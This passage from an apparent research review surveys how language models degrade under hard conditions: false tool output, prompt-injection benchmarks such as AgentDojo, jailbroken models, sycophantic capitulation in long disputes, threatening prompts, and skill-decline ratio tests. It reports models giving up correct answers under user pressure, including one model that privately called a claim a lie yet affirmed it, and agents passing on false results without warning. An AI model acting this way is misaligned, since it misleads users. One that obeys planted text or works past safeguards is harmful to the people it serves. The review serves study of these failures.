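(0.07 × 0.999) / (0.07 × 0.999 + 0.93 × 0.001) ≈ 99%

A model that always deferred to the tool's output would rarely be wrong in practice, but it would fail every time in a test that corrupts every result. Checking again with the same tool wouldn't help, because Yang and colleagues altered the output of every successful run.

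This defense doesn't cover the cruder errors. Agents passed on an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of search runs. The defense also doesn't justify leaving out warnings. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from code, their reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88 to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73%. Across all the models, however, only 4.2% of final answers based on false search or code results included a warning.

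Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same output came in a message from the user. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools. Still, the models could evidently reject most of the false numbers, and often didn't when a tool supplied them.

### Comparing models with people

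A rested accountant who received half a sales table with no sign that anything was missing might well report $32,000 too. Kraishan compares agents' acceptance of false data to people's known tendency to accept wrong output from automated systems when nothing about it looks wrong. But Kraishan didn't test any people, and neither did Kaynar and colleagues, Mazumder and Lia, or Yang and colleagues.

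A fair comparison would give rested experts the same tasks, tool outputs, faults and chances to check as the model. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time with working tools, and a silent fault lowers the experts to 70% and the model to 50%. The experts would share 20 points of the model's 40-point drop, and the other 20 would measure how much worse the model is at noticing the fault or working around it. If the experts also fell to 50%, their shared drop would reflect the difficulty of the fault more than a weakness in the model.

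Adding experts who had missed a night's sleep would test whether the pattern resembles fatigue. Tired people may check less, so they might miss more silent faults than rested people but still react to error messages. A model could show the same pattern without being fatigued, since half of the faults in Kraishan's experiment occurred by the third step.

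## How opponents and pressure lower performance

The phrase "adversarial pressure" covers three things. Hostile text is what an outsider plants in an email, web page or file so that an agent reading it will do something its user never asked for. A disputed answer is a correct answer that a user keeps rejecting. Stressful framing is wording, such as a threat or a deadline, that adds nothing to the task. An agent that attacks a computer network may also face defenders who react to it, which matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) applies "pressure" more broadly, to longer tasks and unreliable tools, which made agents miss users' explicit requirements more often even without an opponent.

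The closest human parallels are deception, social pressure and stress. An agent that obeys planted text resembles a clerk who acts on a forged memo. A model that abandons a correct answer resembles someone who gives in to an insistent colleague. Threats and deadlines correspond to stress. All three can affect rested people, but a long dispute comes closest to fatigue, since people talk of wearing an opponent down.

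### Finishing the task when hostile text is present

The standard test is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in office work, Slack, banking and travel, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of the user's tasks when hostile text was present. The rate was 78.2% in banking but about 50% in travel and office work. A defense that repeated the user's request raised the overall rate to 69.9%, so GPT-4o was able to do some of the tasks it had failed without the defense.

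Some of these failures are weak evidence about the model. In one test case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text had replaced the information needed to pay it, so no agent could have finished the task, however well it resisted the attack.

Other failures happen because the agent obeys hostile text. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compared completion rates on the same tasks with and without such text, and found that all five kinds lowered every model's rate. The drops tended to be larger when agents obeyed more often, since following the hostile request can interfere with the user's task.

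AgentDojo's original hostile text may no longer be a difficult test. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), none of the tested models acted on it in any of the ten tasks, although the researchers had added their own rules to the agents' instructions.

Defenses against attacks can lower a strong model's performance more than the attacks themselves. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that, with no attacks present, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 89.5% of AgentDojo's tasks without a filter against hostile text and 54.4% with one. Ignoring every third-party instruction isn't a solution either, because some are helpful. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, another successor to AgentDojo, as including such instructions.

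Alarming wording might also lower task completion, even when it contains no instructions. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) added threat-related wording to an ordinary tool. On tasks that required the tool, completion fell from 33.9% to 28.6%, although agents still used it in 99.6% of runs. But completion rose by 5.2 points on tasks that didn't use the tool, and the paper treats the effect as only suggestive.

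Some opponents want to use a model's skills rather than disrupt them, so they bypass its safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that bypassing safeguards lowers performance less in stronger models, and that it harms reasoning more than recall.

### How many correct answers models abandon

A single challenge is enough to change some answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed between 13 and 27.5% of their correct judgments. (Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.)

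A challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), challenging every answer raises a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model corrected 12.5% of its wrong answers and abandoned 41.8% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at 23%. If a model with those rates started at 80% accuracy, challenging every answer would lower it to about 49%.

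The balance depends on how much the model may write. *Room to Reconsider* found that full-length replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points compared with short ones, but had far less effect on how often models abandoned right answers. A test that demands a one-word reply therefore exaggerates the net harm. The kind of challenge matters too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 frontier models in about 760,000 controlled replays. The models that changed their answers most when a user asserted the opposite were not generally the ones that changed most when a user only expressed doubt.

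*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer disputes. Another model played a confidently mistaken user and wrote a new argument in response to each reply, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions rested on a false factual assumption and another on a stereotype. A model counted as giving in only if it asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own words. The table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the share of initially correct positions that each commercial model abandoned.

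| Model | Facts, by turn 5 (%) | Facts, by turn 10 (%) | Facts, by turn 25 (%) | Stereotypes, by turn 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 93 | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 | 74 | 91 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 61 | 73 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who labeled 100 of them agreed with it on 88.

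Each conversation ended when the model gave in, so these totals could only rise with length. If models wore down, the hazard rate (the chance of giving in among conversations still going) should have risen too. Claude still held its position on 58 factual questions after turn 5, and it gave in on 20 of them (34%) by turn 10. Of the remaining 38, it gave in on 8 (21%) by turn 15, then on 2 of 30 (7%) by turn 20. For all four models, the hazard was lower after turn 10 than between turns 6 and 10. As with long tasks, the pooled rate may fall because the questions on which models are most likely to give in drop out first, so the data can't rule out wear, although they show no sign of it.

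The opponent's skill had a large effect. DeepSeek gave in on 50% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the simulated user adapted its arguments, and on 20% when the user followed a fixed script. (Both figures include the questions DeepSeek got wrong at the start.)

Newer and more capable models resist short disputes better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scenes with four scripted user turns. The more capable a model was on a public index, the less often it gave in, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of scenes. Capability and release date rose together, so the study can't show which one matters. Only two of the nine scenes concerned facts, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. In the others, users asked for things like a false doctor's note or approval of a reckless plan.

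### Whether the knowledge was lost or only given up

One way to find out is to ask the question again in a new conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A scripted user then contradicted the model up to four times, with increasing insistence. Whenever the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, both in that conversation and in a new one. The table covers the seven small models that gave in on more than 60 questions.

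| Model | Gave in (%) | Right afterward, same conversation (%) | Right afterward, fresh context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9 | 10.8 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 51.7 | 83.3 | 91.1 |

The models still had the knowledge behind the answers they gave up. This result is almost guaranteed, because a fresh context removes the argument. The remaining errors are poor evidence of lost knowledge, since the grader marked some correct answers wrong. Of the eight fresh-context answers from R1-Distill-Qwen 7B that were marked wrong, three stated the right answer in a full sentence, which the grader didn't accept.

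Qwen 3.5 4B gave in on most questions, but when asked again in the same conversation, it nearly always returned to the right answer. Llama 3.2 3B usually stayed wrong. The questions in the two conditions had different wording, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison for 46 of Llama's failures with the same final question. Llama got 16 right with the full argument in its context and 41 in a fresh context. The researchers found no general benefit from a fresh context in six larger models. After 87 cases of giving in, those models were right 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

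When a dispute does leave a lasting effect, a user can't reliably undo it by taking the claim back. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on two sets of questions, 14 combinations in all. Retractions, instructions to ignore the earlier claims and requests to double-check each restored the behavior seen without the dispute in only two or three combinations. Deleting the argument restored it in all 14. Leaving the argument in place but adding trusted evidence raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. The models were not recent and had at most 14 billion parameters.

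Deleting the history also removes anything useful the user said. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that rechecked every reversed answer in fresh contexts. It eliminated the few persistent false answers. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero.

Models' written reasoning also suggests that they often give in without being persuaded. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B eight times per question. On a difficult multiple-choice test, it switched to a wrong answer 17.5% of the time with reasoning turned on and 37.1% with it turned off. With reasoning on, half of the first switches came after reasoning that had reached the right answer. After a single "Are you sure?" on a question about tonsils, the model again worked out that the answer was C but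 replied D.

When commercial models gave in on factual questions, Tang and colleagues found the correct position somewhere in the models' reasoning in 50 to 83% of cases. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, not their weight. At turn 12 it agreed with the user that they detect weight, although in its reasoning it called this a lie and planned a correction, which it left out of its reply. Tang and colleagues' measure is weaker than the one Li and colleagues used, because a model can mention an earlier position without still favoring it.

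### Threats, deadlines and emotional wording

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) asked four inexpensive models 570 questions from a broad knowledge test, ten times in each of seven tones. The threatening versions opened with lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Neutral (%) | Threatening (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | −11.1 |
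| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | +1.3 |

All four changes were statistically significant. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to seven or eight questions out of 570. In standardized units it is 1.6, which would count as very large in psychology, but the figure is this high because it compares the change with the tiny variation between runs.

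Stress is a doubtful explanation for the drops, because extravagant praise lowered Flash-Lite's score by 10.4 points, more than threats did. The threats and the praise were also the longest additions, and Dobariya and Kumar didn't test a neutral passage of the same length. The drops may therefore come partly from the extra text, as with any distractor.

Other tests found little or no effect. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 88.7% with threatening prompts and 89.0% with rude ones, and the ranges over ten runs overlapped almost completely. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite and rude wording in three models. Most differences were not significant, and they shrank further when averaged over subjects.

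Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added a sentence expressing the user's own emotion to questions from six benchmarks. Most scores barely changed, and stronger emotional wording made little difference. On grade-school mathematics, four models' scores changed by −1.3 to +0.1 points with a fearful sentence and by −1.8 to −0.2 points with an angry one. Rewriting the whole question in an emotional style lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so changing the problem's wording mattered more than the emotion. Effects varied most on a test of social judgment, where a speaker's feelings could plausibly be relevant.

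Telling models that the user was in a hurry shortened their answers without making them less accurate. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence saying this. Answers became about 11% shorter on common-sense questions, 8% shorter in mathematics and 6% shorter in graduate-level science. Accuracy changed by no more than about one point on the first two sets. In science it rose by up to 4.2 points, but that set had only 198 questions, so chance may explain part of the gain.

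A similar cue improved results in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), where models negotiated under real-time deadlines. They reached more agreements when every turn included a reminder to act urgently than when every turn showed the time remaining.

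## Whether skills decline together or separately

Long inputs, distractors, rounding, faulty tools and opponents all lower some scores much more than others. Skills may therefore decline separately, but a single shared decline could also affect some skills more than others. Studies that compare many models seem to support a shared decline, since models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest.

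### The general factor

The table gives invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 65 | 80 |

To summarize such a table, researchers put the tests on a common scale and find the weighted average of the scores that varies most from model to model. Here it accounts for about 86% of the variation. The rest comes from exceptions such as model B, which beats C in mathematics but trails it on the other two tests. When one dimension accounts for much of the variation across many tests, psychologists call it a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904.

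Language models have a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities as well, but a four-ability structure didn't fit the data, and they found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

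Part of the gap between models and people comes from test length. A model can answer thousands of questions in a row, but people would get tired, so human tests are shorter and give noisier scores. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation between models' scores was 0.63.

Later samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. For frontier models, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79%. (The methods differ in how they treat variation that is peculiar to one test, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.)

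The general factor may have weakened when models trained to reason at length arrived. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated how much of the variation in models' scores on four tests the largest dimension accounted for. The share was 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for four later models. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, which separates deep search from broad recall, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Even four unrelated tests would typically give around 60% in a sample of four models. When Krakauer pooled 19 models on five tests, the largest dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, or 77% after removing the general improvement over time.

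It's also unclear what the factor measures. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a factor that accounted for 72% of the variation shared by 19 tasks, but argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and converted the scores to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

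However, the scores split almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns converted them to log-odds without including size, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference. In *One Capability or Many?*, by contrast, converting the scores to log-odds made the largest dimension even more dominant. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the choice of models, tests and scale.

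### Why comparing models doesn't answer the question

General-factor analyses describe how models differ from one another. They don't measure how any one model's scores change when its conditions get harder, so even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that skills decline together.

Skills that correlate across models needn't decline together within one model. Taller people tend to be heavier, so overall size accounts for much of the variation in both height and weight, but a person who diets loses weight without getting shorter. Similarly, larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, which makes skills correlate across models. A long prompt or a broken tool changes neither a model's size nor its training, so it needn't lower the same skills in the same proportions as making the model smaller or training it less would.

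Unrelated skills can also decline together. For example, turning off the lights in a room full of specialists from different fields would make all of them worse at their jobs.

### The ratio test

To find out whether skills decline together, a researcher has to test several skills in the same model under several conditions. If there is one shared decline, each drop is the product of two numbers:

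drop = sensitivity of the skill × severity of the condition

Suppose mathematics is twice as sensitive as recall, and condition A is three times as severe as condition B. If B lowers recall by 5 points, it lowers mathematics by 10, while A lowers them by 15 and 30. Mathematics always drops more, but A does three times as much harm as B to both skills. In general, dividing a skill's drop under one condition by its drop under another cancels the sensitivity:

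drop under A / drop under B = severity of A / severity of B

If the decline is shared, the ratio should therefore be the same for every skill. If the ratios differ by more than expected by chance, at least two things are declining.

Equal ratios wouldn't prove that the declines share a cause inside the model. Romanou and colleagues found that quotation marks around the prompt probably stopped one Llama model from answering in the required form. A formatting problem like this can lower every score without affecting the skills.

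### CogLoadBench

The most suitable data come from CogLoadBench, a benchmark that Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) introduced in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. It keeps each problem the same and changes only how the prompt presents it. The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of task, using 200 problems for each task and condition.

In one mathematics problem, Julia has 276 tarts, gives away 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10, and the model must work out how many she has left. In the context chains, an invented substance turns into another, five times in a row, and the model must trace the last substance back to the first. In the analogies, the prompt shows short codes changed by the same rule, such as "ho" becoming "!ho", and the model must apply that rule to a new code. Most prompts contained ten problems (five for analogies),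 but the model had to answer only one.

Two of the conditions make the target problem harder to follow. Shuffling mixes the lines of all the problems together but labels each line to show where it belongs. Underspecification replaces an explicit detail with one the model has to infer. The table gives average scores for the five models, with a separate clean score for each condition.

| Skill | Clean (%) | Shuffled (%) | Clean (%) | Underspecified (%) |
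|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.5 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Context chains | 97.9 | 83.7 | 91.3 | 54.4 |
| Analogies | 49.7 | 18.5 | 48.6 | 37.3 |

Shuffling lowered mathematics more than context chains (34.4 versus 14.2 percentage points), while underspecification lowered context chains more (36.9 versus 7.9).

But points are misleading near the top of the scale. When the context chains fell from 97.9% to 83.7%, the share of wrong answers rose almost eightfold, from 2.1% to 16.3%. In mathematics, the larger drop in points raised it only about fourfold. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

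log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of right answers. The next table gives the same drops in log-odds.

| Skill | Drop when shuffled | Drop when underspecified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.94 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| Context chains | 2.21 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| Analogies | 1.47 | 0.46 | 3.2 |

On this scale the order no longer reverses, because context chains fell more than mathematics under both conditions. But shuffling did about three times as much harm as underspecification in mathematics and analogies, while the two did about equal harm in context chains. The ratios for mathematics and context chains are about four standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

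### What the ratios show

The unequal ratios rule out a single shared decline only if each condition is equally severe for every task. Underspecification probably wasn't equally severe, because Gupta and colleagues had to construct it differently for each task. In mathematics, they replaced a person's name with "the first person mentioned". In the context chains, they replaced one of the substances with "the latter", and in the analogies they hid all but one of the example answers. Performance may have dropped most on the context chains because "the latter" was harder to work out than the missing information in the other tasks.

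Another reason the analogy scores are hard to interpret is that they fell well below chance when the lines were shuffled. The prompt listed the only three rules that could apply, so choosing one at random would give the right answer about a third of the time, but the models scored 18.5%. They had probably applied the wrong rule or stopped following the format, so the drop is a poor measure of lost skill.

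A better comparison uses mathematics and context chains under two conditions that work the same way for both. One is shuffling, and the other is placing the target among 49 other problems instead of alone. In mathematics, shuffling did 1.9 times as much harm as the extra problems, measured in log-odds and averaged over the five models. In context chains, it did 1.7 times as much. These ratios are close enough to be consistent with a single shared decline.

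But the averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the ratios, in log-odds, for four of the five. It omits Llama 3.1 8B, which got every context chain right before shuffling, so its log-odds there are infinite.

| Model | Shuffling vs. underspecification, mathematics | Shuffling vs. underspecification, context chains | Shuffling vs. 50 problems, mathematics | Shuffling vs. 50 problems, context chains |
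|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.7 | 0.4 | 16 | 0.4 |

Shuffling and extra problems had similar relative effects on both skills in the smallest Qwen model, but not in the two largest models. Gemma lost 11 points in mathematics and 34.5 in context chains when it had to find the target among 50 problems. When the lines were out of order, it lost 35 in mathematics and 9.5 in context chains. The final scores show the same reversal: 78% and 62% in mathematics, 60.5% and 87% in context chains. No change of scale can remove it, because each condition produced the lower score on one of the tasks. (The ratio of 16 for Qwen3-14B is very imprecise, since the extra problems lowered its mathematics score by only 1.5 points.)

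Another condition lowered average accuracy on two tasks and raised it on a third. Gupta and colleagues replaced distractors on other topics with distractors that shared the target's topic but required different reasoning. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.7% in mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% in analogies, but rose from 93.8% to 97.8% in context chains. The researchers note that the names in the question identify the right chain, which would explain why similar distractors did no harm there, but not why accuracy rose. They also constructed these distractors differently from task to task.

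The CogLoadBench results therefore suggest that skills decline separately, at least in some small models. However, all three tasks are artificial, and the models gave only a brief explanation with each answer. Gupta and colleagues found that extra documents also lowered the average score of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models, by 26.9 points on questions about contracts and 22.0 on questions about scientific papers. But both tests involve answering questions from documents, so they can't show whether different skills decline together in larger models.

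### Conditions by skills

The next table lists results for the other conditions. Figures from different rows aren't comparable, because each study used its own models and tests. A dash means the table has no result for that combination, though someone may have tested it.

| Condition | Study | Stored knowledge | Using facts in the prompt | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer input | Yen and colleagues | — | Finding a fact hardly changed | Some models lost up to 80% of their score on state tracking |
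| Text that resembles the question | Lee and colleagues | — | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4.5 points in mathematics |
| Rounding to 3 bits | Zhou and colleagues | Llama lost 37% of its margin over chance | — | Llama lost 82% of its mathematics score |
| False tool output | Yang, Song and colleagues | Models gave up 56% of right answers after a search | — | Models gave up 34% of right answers after running code |
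| A user who keeps disagreeing | Tang, Wei and colleagues | Commercial models gave up 64 to 97% of right answers | — | — |
| Bypassed safeguards | Zhu, Wang and colleagues | Less harm | — | More harm |

Longer input harmed reasoning the most, while text that resembled the question most harmed the use of facts in the prompt. These patterns would be strong evidence that the two skills decline separately if they appeared in the same model, but they come from different models, and Lee and colleagues used much shorter distractors for mathematics.

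In the row for false tool output, both the type of question and the type of tool vary, because the knowledge questions came with a search tool and the others with a code tool. Models may trust search results more than the output of code. The figures for disputes cover only factual questions, so they don't show whether a model that gives up a fact under pressure would give up a calculation as easily.

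### Whether small errors explain the pattern

Multi-step reasoning declines more than recall of stored knowledge under both rounding and bypassed safeguards. One simple explanation is that errors compound across steps. If a condition lowers accuracy on each step from 99% to 95%, accuracy falls 4 points on a one-step question but about 30 points on a ten-step task. Reasoning would then look fragile under any condition that lowered accuracy per step, even if no individual step was more fragile than recalling a fact.

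This explanation fits part of the evidence on quantization. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate curves for memorization, application and reasoning. Reasoning was the most sensitive to numerical precision, which the paper attributes to errors that accumulate at each step of a long deduction. A similar calculation for the Llama model rounded to 3 bits implied that accuracy per step in mathematics fell by about a fifth, less than the loss on single knowledge questions.

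But the same paper found that memorization was especially sensitive to calibration, in which sample text guides the rounding. Different choices within quantization therefore seem to harm different skills. If all the harm came from small errors adding up, a change that harmed memorization should harm reasoning even more.

CogLoadBench provides a sharper test because its context chains and mathematics problems have similar numbers of steps, with five links in a chain and about four calculations in a typical problem. If accumulated errors fully explained the decline, scores on the two tasks should fall about equally under each condition. Instead, Gemma lost three times as many points on context chains as on mathematics among 50 problems, and the reverse was true when the lines were shuffled.

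Underspecification doesn't fit the explanation either, since it changes only one detail of the problem. Average accuracy fell to 60% of its clean value on the context chains and to 91% in mathematics. Many of the chains broke because of a single difficult link, without errors accumulating over several steps.

Accuracy fell most on the analogies as examples were added, even though they involve the least work, since the model only has to recognize one rule and apply it. The models averaged 75.5% with one set of examples and 38.3% with 20, not far above the one-third expected from choosing randomly among the three rules. With 20 problems, accuracy on mathematics and context chains fell by only 2.5 points each. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model only needs to ignore an extra mathematics problem, while an extra analogy gives it another rule that it might apply by mistake.

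A loss can therefore look larger in a long task because the task has more steps. Whether a condition does more harm to arithmetic or to following a chain depends on what the condition interferes with, not on the number of steps.

### Whether the conditions share a mechanism

Different conditions could still disrupt the same process inside a model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of corrupting text, including typos, random replacements, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They measured how each one changed the output of six small models and examined what happened inside the 2019 model GPT-2.

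Input errors that change a model's output by similar amounts can differ in their other effects. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words in GPT-2's input at random, the model's output changed by almost the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But its prediction error rose from 3.9 on the original text to 8.6 with replaced tokens and 7.4 with replaced words. At high rates, typos reduced the number of independent ways in which the model's internal states varied in the early layers, while random tokens increased it.

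There was also some overlap. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on corrupted text while restoring one attention head at a time to its state on the clean text. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to generally repaired more of the damage, both for random tokens (correlation 0.74) and for shuffled ones (0.60). Chan and colleagues caution that these heads may simply have more influence on the output in general. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they measured how well models predicted and continued text, not their performance on particular skills.

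Gupta and colleagues looked for a shared internal sign of difficulty in the CogLoadBench models. They took 30 measurements of a model's internal activity as it read a prompt and trained a small classifier on them to tell harder presentations from easier ones. They then tested the classifier on a condition left out of its training data. The table shows how often it scored a harder prompt above an easier one, where chance is 50%.

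| Condition left out of training | Harder prompt scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| More problems in the prompt | 98.9 |
| Shuffled lines | 75.4 |
| Similar distractors | 57.9 |
| Underspecification | 47.0 |
| A second task to do at the same time | 45.8 |

The classifier recognized extra problems and, less reliably, shuffled lines, but it did little better than chance on similar distractors and no better than chance on the other two conditions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single internal direction represents all of these difficulties. After training on just four pairs of prompts with a second task, however, the classifier recognized that condition 97% of the time.

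The classifier can detect a condition without measuring how much that condition impairs the model. Gupta and colleagues trained it on labels assigned in advance, so prompts with similar distractors counted as harder even for context chains, where accuracy had gone up. In the experiment, the conditions left different traces inside these models, but those traces might still lead to a common failure later, when the model writes its answer, so whether the conditions share a mechanism is still unknown.

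### Comparison with the human pattern

Sleep loss harms people's sustained attention most and their reasoning least. In the models, the skill that declines most depends on the condition, and rounding to 3 bits nearly reverses the human order.

People might not pass the ratio test either. In the experiment by Lo and colleagues, a night without sleep harmed sustained attention roughly 2.5 times as much as six short nights did, and working memory 9 times as much. But the short nights lowered working memory by only 1%, too little for a reliable ratio, and both conditions are forms of sleep loss. A fair comparison would give people and models the same tasks under the same conditions. Gupta and colleagues have set out how they expect people to perform on CogLoadBench but haven't yet tested anyone.

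Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models the same tests, though without tiring the people first. In one test, the participant opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored near zero when the harder version showed the boxes only as an image. In one image version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. The people mainly had trouble remembering their moves, while the models had trouble using information already in front of them.

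The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for people and for models. Roughly the same versions were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, similar to the agreement between one person and another. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. The comparison covered only 11 people and ten models, most of them from 2025.

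One kind of model error resembles an effect of sleep loss. In a card-sorting test, the participant has to work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Weaker models often stopped following a rule they had already found, or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out. The sleep-deprived volunteers studied by Whitney and colleagues similarly kept responding to the old target after the researchers had announced a new one. The models, however, had not done any long work before making these errors.

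## What this means for testing dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Most of these tests come close to the clean condition. The tools work, nobody resists, and the testers have often switched off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. Some skeptics think the results exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one skeptical argument that Claude Mythos Preview may be less dangerous than Anthropic had warned, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

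The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that tests overstate the danger, because safeguards may have prevented one, or attackers may have needed more time. A better argument for the skeptics starts from deployment conditions and makes five claims: real conditions lower a model's performance, they lower it on the dangerous skill as well as on ordinary tests, attackers can't remove them, attackers can't overcome them by trying again, and stronger models won't outgrow them. If all five claims are true, tests under ideal conditions overstate the danger. If any one is false, that conclusion is doubtful. For example, a condition that greatly lowers a model's score still gives no protection if attackers can remove it.

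Even if the argument is right, a test run under ideal conditions may still measure capability correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat its result as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed.

There is plenty of evidence that harder conditions lower performance, but little of it comes from dangerous tasks. The CogLoadBench ratios suggest that skills decline at least partly separately, so a 20-point drop in mathematics doesn't predict a 20-point drop in hacking. Only tests of dangerous tasks can settle whether harder conditions lower performance on them too.

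### Biology questions and laboratory work

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions related to biosecurity to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

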